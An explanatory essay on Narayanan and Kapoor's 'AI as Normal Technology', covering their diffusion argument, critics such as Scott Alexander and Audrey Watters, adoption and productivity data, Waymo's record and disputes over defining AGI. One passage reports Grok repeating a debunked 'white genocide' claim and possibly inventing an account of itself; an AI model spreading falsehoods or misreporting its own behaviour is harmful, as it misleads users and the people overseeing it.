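# Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" and the timing of advanced AI

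## What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and build on, and that it will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, through the decisions of the people and organisations that adopt it. Their thesis has since become a standard reference point in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive and what will follow.

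Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directed its Center for Information Technology Policy when the pair's first book came out in 2024. Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was then finishing a doctorate in computer science at Princeton, according to *‘AI Snake Oil’*, Princeton Engineering's interview with the two.

People who hold the view they oppose often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI of roughly human level that can respond flexibly across a wide range of domains, and superintelligence means AI that exceeds people in practically all domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper critical of the picture behind these terms, gives these as the common usages, but definitions differ, and some of the later disagreement depends on those differences. People with "short timelines"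 expect AGI, or AI of comparable effect, within a few years. A well-known example is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published two weeks before the essay. According to Ethan Zuckerman's summary in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents in the scenario become better than people at virtually every task within two years.

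Narayanan and Kapoor reject that timetable, but they did not start out by arguing about timetables. They started with products that do not work.

### Snake oil and the ladder of generality

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that confusion about AI starts with the word itself, which covers technologies as different as chatbots and the software banks use to score loan applicants. They compare this to a language whose only word for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft is "vehicle". Its speakers would argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side meant bicycles and the other lorries.

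In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor were cautiously optimistic about generative AI, which produces text, pictures or speech. They thought its progress was real but its products were immature. Predictive AI forecasts what a particular person will do or need, so that an institution can decide whom to hire, jail or insure. They found snake oil in this category, meaning products that do not do what their sellers promise and perhaps never can. One of their cases comes from Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65. An AI tool estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway.

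A single case cannot show that the whole category fails, but the Fragile Families Challenge comes closer to showing it. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, described giving research teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the household had been evicted, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. Predictions were scored by R², which compares a model's squared errors with the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the average. The best scores among the 160 teams with valid entries were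 about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A plain regression on four variables (the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, plus a related measure from age nine) did only slightly worse.

The pattern of the errors suggests a limit in the data, or in how predictable lives are, more than a weakness of the algorithms of 2017. The entries' predictions were closer to one another than even the best were to the truth, and the size of an error depended heavily on the family and hardly at all on the technique. Salganik and colleagues warn that they tested one set of outcomes in one study, and richer data might do better. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that richer data would help much in criminal justice. Three defendants with the same age, record and family history get the same risk score, even if one is remorseful, the police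 arrested another by mistake, and the third means to offend again.

None of this is an argument against chatbots. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the pair's work in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, described the book as two books in one, the second surprisingly bullish about generative models. This second book bears on the timing of advanced AI, mainly through the "ladder of generality", an image in the fifth chapter.

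The ladder is a history of computing in which each rung is a more flexible and general way of getting a machine to do things. Below the first rung is special-purpose hardware, which can do only one job. The first rung is programmable computers, and the second is stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in memory. The third is machine learning, in which a system learns rules from examples, and the fourth is deep learning, which does this with many-layered neural networks. The fifth is pretrained models, which learn from a large body of data before anyone gives them a particular job. The sixth is instruction-tuned models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which users can direct in ordinary words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nobody yet knows what the seventh rung is or whether the ladder leads to a dead end. The ladder therefore leaves room for AI far more general than that of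 2024, but because its top is unknown, the pace of progress so far can't be used to predict a date for AGI.

### The essay of April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* dealt with AI in the present and near term. They explain in *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* that "AI as Normal Technology" follows on from the book and offers a framework for thinking about AI's future effects.

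Narayanan and Kapoor intend the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat AI. They say that AI is a tool, that people can and should remain in control of it, and that this requires neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic policy. They contrast this view with utopian and dystopian visions, both of which, they say, portray AI as something like a separate species. Most of the controversy has been about the prediction, which a reader can doubt while agreeing that current chatbots are tools.

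The essay has four parts:

- Part I argues that economic and social transformation will take decades, because AI methods, the applications that use them, and people's adoption of those applications each move at their own speed.
- Part II describes a world with much more advanced AI in which people and organisations keep control, and in which controlling AI makes up a growing share of what people do at work.
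- Part III goes through accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and argues that the right precautions look quite different if AI is normal technology.
- Part IV turns to policy, and recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the capacity to absorb and respond to harms that nobody foresaw, over drastic measures against a superintelligence.

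Narayanan and Kapoor offer all this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, which leaves a gap for anyone who wants to act on the thesis. A median implies that things are as likely to go faster as slower, but doesn't indicate how much faster. Someone who puts the chance of upheaval within ten years at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent could both accept "decades" as the median, yet they would want very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor did try to make some predictions that could show them wrong, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

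They also decline to look past the world of Part II. They say AI progress will not stop there, but they do not know what comes next. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when a thoughtful person could usefully have planned for an industrial world but would have wasted effort trying to foresee electricity or computers. The comparison depends on their openly stated assumption that there will be no "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from today's AI to something vastly more powerful. If that assumption is wrong, the world beyond Part II could arrive before anyone has time to prepare.

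### What the thesis leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", as they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). The most common misreading is that they expect AI to stop improving. Interest in their essay surged in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor told their new readers that this reaction made no sense, because a weak release is not evidence for their view. They considered GPT-5 a success in a different way, as a sign that AI companies were shifting their focus from models to products. GPT-5 chose automatically between faster and slower modes of answering, which brought "thinking" models to people who had hardly used them.

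Narayanan and Kapoor said that the argument also applies in reverse, so a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them either. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about AI's effects, which comes slowly, can settle the matter, however dramatic the news about what AI can do.

The guide also restates the thesis in a modest form. A long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to changes in society, and benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Individuals, firms and governments therefore have many points at which they can influence AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who accepts this causal picture already subscribes to the thesis, which they call a very weak claim, close to a tautology for many readers.

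"AI as Normal Technology" also makes a separate, strong claim that the steps in this chain will take decades. One can accept every step and still think that AI will complete them all in five years. When people from the AI 2027 side asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025, a prediction that could prove false. They concede that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Their economic and safety arguments are largely independent, though, and they think it coherent to accept one without the other.

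### The quarrel over "normal"

The word "normal" in the title has caused nearly as much argument as the thesis. Some readers find it far too mild for the future Narayanan and Kapoor foresee, in which much of human work consists of supervising AI. That would be a larger change than the internet brought, and arguably larger than the Industrial Revolution, which mechanised physical labour but left the thinking to people.

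Writing in Prospect, Zuckerman is deeply sympathetic to the argument, but he thinks "normal" suggests that AI is as understandable as earlier technologies. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with the debunked claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. A faulty hidden instruction from the company was the likely cause, but part of the evidence was Grok's own account of itself, which it might have made up. Programmers of Zuckerman's generation expected to make mistakes, but they also expected the computer to be stubbornly logical, and they can no longer count on that.

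Narayanan and Kapoor have made some concessions. They wrote in the guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw, and AI companions are already having some. They said "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but it would not have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. Their clarification addresses unpredictable social effects, but it does not quite answer Zuckerman's point that the tool itself is hard to predict.

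Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, rejects the word "normal" from the opposite direction. In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about snake oil. She thinks AI still does not work as advertised, and suggests that society may just have grown used to the deception. She grants that the label was meant to counter hype and prophecies of doom, but she hears in it a story of inevitable progress, with AI as the next in a long line of technologies. Drawing on the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production*, she argues that corporate and military interests shape what engineers build, and that the questions to ask about AI are about power.

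This criticism is partly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor never called generative AI snake oil in the book, so their views changed less than she suggests, and in the essay they reject the idea that technology determines its own course. Her charge that they treat AI as inevitable is harder to dismiss, because they write at length about how quickly society will adopt AI and what stands in the way, but much less about whether society should refuse it.

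Ohm likes the label because it puts the burden of proof on those who say that the coming decades will be unlike anything before. But he shares some of Watters's unease. In Jotwell he criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for relying too much on resilience and saying too little about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful. The burden-of-proof argument also gives people only a starting point when they lack evidence, and it weakens as evidence comes in.

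### The position in November 2026

By late 2026 the pair had applied the framework to legal services, software engineering and scientific research, among other fields, as the index of their essays in *at a glance* records. On 10 November they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, or STABL. Its founding statement, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, rests on four theses:

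- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits to society.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
- Existing institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform.
- Managing the risks takes a broad set of defences, of which alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) is only one, and resilience is the most neglected.

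The second thesis is the core of the 2025 essay. In that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that controlling AI needed no drastic intervention; in 2026 they write that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, since the first is about restraining AI and the second is about reforming the organisations that use it. But the 2026 statement rules out reading "normal" to mean that little needs to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

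Narayanan and Kapoor place themselves on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the downstream bottlenecks. Technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every bottleneck, is at the top left. Narayanan and Kapoor find this belief among the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing capabilities. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them are at the bottom right. STABL puts their own view at the top right, because they take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

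In their medical example, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the opposite camp replies that clinical trials take years, whatever AI does for drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with this reply but think the conversation usually stops too soon, before anyone asks whether people can make trials faster, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulation.

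The chart is favorable to the people who drew it, as such charts tend to be. Watters is hard to place on it because she objects to who holds power over the technology and does not defend existing institutions as they stand. The chart also leaves out a dispute about the present. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied to the 2025 essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain in the guide that his reply doesn't engage with what they say about the speed of diffusion, the spread of AI through society. They add that they and the AI 2027 side disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, a question that data can help answer.

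## Why they expect AI's effects to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from research to widespread use into four stages and ask what limits the speed of each. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the stages invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (building products with those methods), adoption (a person, team or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread, including changes to organisations, norms and laws). They adapted the stages from diffusion-of-innovations theory, a body of social science about how new practices spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example, a measure and one or more speed limits for each stage.

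| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) | Herding among researchers |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a product | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
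| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

### The speed limits

AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field is herding again, crowding into a popular idea and neglecting unfashionable ones, now that nearly everyone builds on the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

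Conformity in AI research is the weakest of the limits. In the AI Futures Project's response to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander grants that conformity could one day slow AI research, but sees no sign of it in the pace so far. In any case, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

The gap between capability and reliability matters more. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from the exam, and a model that passes may still invent court cases. The gap is especially troublesome for agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step job only about 60 per cent of the time. Closing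 the gap takes slow product engineering, and benchmark scores for single steps give little idea of how much of that work remains.

Once a product works, people still have to learn what it is good for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching models automatically. So some apparent learning curves are product flaws that a company can fix with a single release.

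Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes settings. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of predictive AI and found that most still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to delay adopting these tools, and regulators often require them to.

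In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the diffusion of AI to the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years to raise productivity. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little. Owners had to redesign the whole factory around production lines, and then change how they organised and trained workers. Some institutions take even longer to change. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

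Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on history, mainly that of electricity and computing, so how strong it is depends on whether AI meets the same obstacles those technologies did. They do not estimate how much delay each of these four limits would add.

### Learning from use, and the case of driverless cars

Slow adoption may also slow innovation. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Much of the remaining knowledge consists of trade secrets or things that people in an organisation know but have never written down. A product therefore improves after people use it, it fails, and its makers fix the problem. The better version can take on harder jobs, where it fails in new ways.

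Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the loop with two systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle on real roads, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. Going from a thousand miles to a hundred million takes about 17 doublings. A program playing itself can complete them in an afternoon, while a car company has to satisfy itself, its passengers and the authorities before each one. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra separates the delay from waiting for data from the delay that arises because people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

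Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. He thinks AI takes longer because it learns less from each hour of experience, and that this inefficiency need not be permanent.

He has a point about learning, but learning to drive safely is different from proving it. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving, so even a perfect driver would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles to show statistically that it killed fewer people than human drivers do. States license teenagers on much less evidence, but a teenager's bad habits affect only one car at a time, while a flaw in a fleet's software is in every car at once.

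Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now covered that kind of distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Crash rates for other companies can't be calculated because, unlike Waymo, they don't volunteer their mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

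Regulators still had concerns despite this record. In late 2025 Waymo became the first company to offer fully driverless taxi rides on American freeways, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said nobody had been hurt, and its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Sataua reports.

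Narayanan and Kapoor would predict such a ban for a safety-critical use, since good average performance did not make up for bad behaviour in an unusual situation. The two decades before the ban are weaker evidence for slow diffusion, because for most of that time driverless cars weren't good enough for anyone to adopt. A more capable AI might have shortened the wait considerably, though it would still have had to satisfy the regulator.

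### Programming, the fast case

Most of these obstacles don't apply to programming. Mistakes are usually easy to reverse, programmers like new tools, and most software doesn't need a regulator's approval. If AI's abilities quickly lead to more output in any field, they should do so in programming.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined its public records with Microsoft's data on AI use, and matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Their data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The combined effect of all three shrinks at each step towards a finished product:

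| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Lines of code, the crudest measure, rose about seventeenfold. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which people still have to review the code and manage the release, so their capacity limits total output. The model's central number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as they become more interchangeable. They estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, which means AI's output is a poor replacement for human effort.

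A stripped-down example shows how much this matters. Take a single step in which AI's output A and human effort H have equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for total output Y is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, Y is 1. If AI then produces an unlimited amount of code while people do no more than before, the term with A shrinks to zero and Y rises to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, a gain of about 26 per cent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output has a ceiling under any weights that leave people a share of the work.

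Consumers may be a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

The programming evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism better than their timetable. Between 2022 and 2026, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and the full set of tools raised them by 30 per cent. If later tools also review and release software, the share of work left to humans, which limits the gains, will shrink. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where gains could be larger or smaller, and its figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

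### How much AI people use at work

To gauge AI use across the whole economy, Narayanan and Kapoor start from a survey that made headlines for how many people had tried generative AI. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024. But most used it only occasionally, and the survey's economists estimated that it assisted just 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours.

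The economists estimated AI's effect on productivity by assuming that it makes people 25 per cent more productive at the tasks they use it for, the median result of five randomised studies. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* gives the calculation. Multiplying 25 per cent by the share of work hours in which people use AI, 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, gives an increase of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent in output per hour across the economy. CFO Dive reported that the economists called this estimate "highly speculative".

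The numbers have risen since. In the published version of the study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that 45 per cent of adults under 65 used generative AI in late 2024, and that 1 to 7 per cent of work hours were AI-assisted. Assuming the same 25 per cent gain in those hours, overall labour productivity would rise by 0.25 to 1.75 per cent. Workers report time savings equivalent to 1.4 per cent of all work hours, which is within that range.

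Half of employed Americans used AI at work in February 2026, up from 21 per cent in mid-2023, according to a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 13 per cent used it daily. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, September 2026) called adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but fewer than half of workers use it in most of them.

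There are also signs that AI is affecting output. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that industries whose workers reported more time saved had also seen faster productivity growth, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, though something else about those industries could explain the correlation. Long-range projections from early data are modest. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and by nearly 3 per cent by 2055, but notes that new data or better AI could change these estimates significantly.

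Under the hours calculation, a 25 per cent gain per assisted hour could raise productivity by at most 25 per cent, even if AI assisted every hour of work in the country. The method works better for a chatbot that helps someone write a report than for an agent. A person might spend one minute instructing an agent that then works all night, and a survey of work hours would record only that minute. The calculation would leave out AI workers that did whole jobs. The figures are a fair guide to AI's effects in 2024, but they become less informative as people hand over longer tasks.

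### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have been looking at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. He argues that people can fit AI into their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, because it is so general and in some ways so like a person.

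Generative AI seems to have spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20 per cent after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive and that its owners may have used it for many more hours, so AI may even have spread more slowly when measured by intensity of use. But the computer is a poor comparison for either side, because AI is software that runs on devices people already own. Search engines, social media and smartphone apps are more similar to AI, and they spread in years. A survey of adults also misses the AI that companies build into their own systems. Bick, Blandin and Deming originally found that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, but in the published version they say it spread faster.

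Revenue is better evidence of use than user numbers, because people seldom keep paying for something they don't use. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, agreed that early user numbers prove little but pointed out that AI companies' revenue has grown at nearly unprecedented speed. Alexander similarly argues in his reply for the AI Futures Project that what people are willing to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them, and that this has been growing historically fast. However, revenue doesn't measure what customers produce with AI.

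Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far faster than other apps, because some of those apps were useless until a user's friends had joined, and Spotify was at first open only by invitation. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They make the same point about doctors. In an American Medical Association survey a majority used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. That is far below Alexander's 76 per cent, and neither figure shows how often AI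 changed a patient's treatment.

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, also finds the pattern familiar. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he describes people learning from early adopters, trying a tool and keeping it if it helps, with most waiting until its usefulness is obvious. He adds that when employers impose a tool, managers decide to adopt it. Such orders may spread AI faster than personal habits would.

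Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about the whole economy, so they need figures for the intensity and results of AI use, such as hours of use, finished software and productivity. The evidence so far mostly supports their claim, although the trend is upward and the hours estimates date from 2024. Alexander's argument requires much less adoption. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military, so slow uptake in hospitals or law firms would hardly delay it. National averages therefore cannot refute him. But when he cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, or 800 million dollars in Defense Department contracts, he is also relying on counts of users and spending. Alexander needs evidence of how much AI speeds up research inside the AI companies.

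## Why they say AGI is not a milestone

In May 2025, a month after their essay on normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone, because there is no level of capability at which AI's effects on the world suddenly change. In their view, AI changes society only as fast as people build products, adopt them and reorganise around them, so little should happen on the day a laboratory finishes AGI. On this account, if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently.

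Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, could be certain whether they had succeeded, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't. The bomb also had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War, and it reshaped world politics for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that nobody will be able to say exactly when AGI came into existence, and that it will have no immediate impact. They consider even a long-run transformation of the economy uncertain.

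Narayanan and Kapoor were writing while people argued over whether o3, an OpenAI model trained to search the web and use other software while it reasons, was AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think Cowen's view was crazy. They imagined a far more competent system with the same design. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat anyone, and it would arguably meet several definitions of AGI. But it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience without retraining, and they expected it to fail badly at many real-world tasks.

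A similar argument broke out in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor were right at least about observability, since three people near the top of the industry disagreed about whether AGI existed when the model was already on the market.

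### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but have to define it by properties of the system itself, which are only loosely linked to those effects. They see the confusion over definitions as a result of this mismatch. They sort the definitions into three kinds and find a fault in each.

Some definitions of AGI are based on its effect on the world. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like this definition in principle because such systems would unquestionably matter. But nobody can test in a laboratory whether a system meets it, because whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what people let it do. An AI can't replace a medical researcher unless society allows it to run large experiments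 on patients, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. Nobody can simulate working life well enough to settle the question in advance, either. The definition can therefore be used to identify AGI only after AI has spread through the economy, which is too late to provide a warning.

Other researchers define AGI by whether a system understands cause and effect, plans, and picks up new skills as people do. These internal processes are hard to observe, so researchers test behaviour instead. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. But engineers keep building systems that pass such tests without humanlike internal processes. This definition is also too strict for someone interested in AI's effects. AI is "jagged", superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others, and it could transform the economy long before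 it became humanlike in every respect.

The most common definitions of AGI use test scores. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such targets encourage companies to build systems that beat the test without necessarily being useful. Scores also depend on the set-up. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without written instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If the threshold for AGI were 90 per cent, the model would meet it only with the second set-up.

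The faults in the definitions of AGI show that it is hard to recognise, but not that it is unimportant. Epidemics are serious even though nobody can name the exact case at which an outbreak becomes one. The claim that nothing in particular will happen when AGI arrives therefore depends mainly on the argument about slow diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also accepted something like a threshold. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), written jointly with members of the AI 2027 side, describes AI as a normal technology until "strong AGI" appears, if it ever does. It leaves open whether AI would still be normal afterwards, which is what the two sides disagree about.

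### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasts of AGI often differ by decades, and part of the reason is that they give dates for different things.

| Who | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already here |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65% likely) |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
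| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster) |

Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which leaves out the feats of exceptional people. He called his 65 per cent estimate provisional. Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with him, sets a much higher standard. His "Einstein Test", which most people would fail, is whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, describes the test and the forecast). The two men work at the same company and their dates are only a year or two apart, but an AI could meet Legg's definition and still fall far short of Hassabis's.

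The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), set a different sort of condition. AI must beat professionals at the 90th percentile of their occupation in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Requiring every occupation makes a large difference, because the date then depends on the last one AI masters. Suppose there are 100 such occupations, and AI has a 95 per cent chance of mastering each by a certain year. If the chances were independent, the probability of mastering all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The effect is weaker in practice because one advance helps in many occupations at once, but the requirement still pushes the date back.

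Definitions don't explain the whole gap. The institute's medians also assume that the milestone comes this century, and without that assumption the panel's dates would be later still. But the panel answered in April and May 2026, and superforecasters have a poor recent record on AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months of errors can't show whether 2047 is wrong, but they are a reason to give the later dates less weight than the forecasters' reputation suggests.

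Narayanan now thinks that the term "AGI" has to be broken up into separate concepts. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) distinguished four ideas that people treat as one: recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), humanlike AI, economically transformative AI, and superintelligence. He said that none of them implies any of the others. He compared the term to a single name for all the islands of Hawaii, which is good enough for explorers who are far away but confusing once they get close.

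He also agreed, in one sense, with the people who say AGI is already here, because he thought today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. On this view, the main obstacles come after a model is built, and people will gradually remove them. A hospital or a ministry therefore can't use the date a better model arrives to predict when its own work will change.

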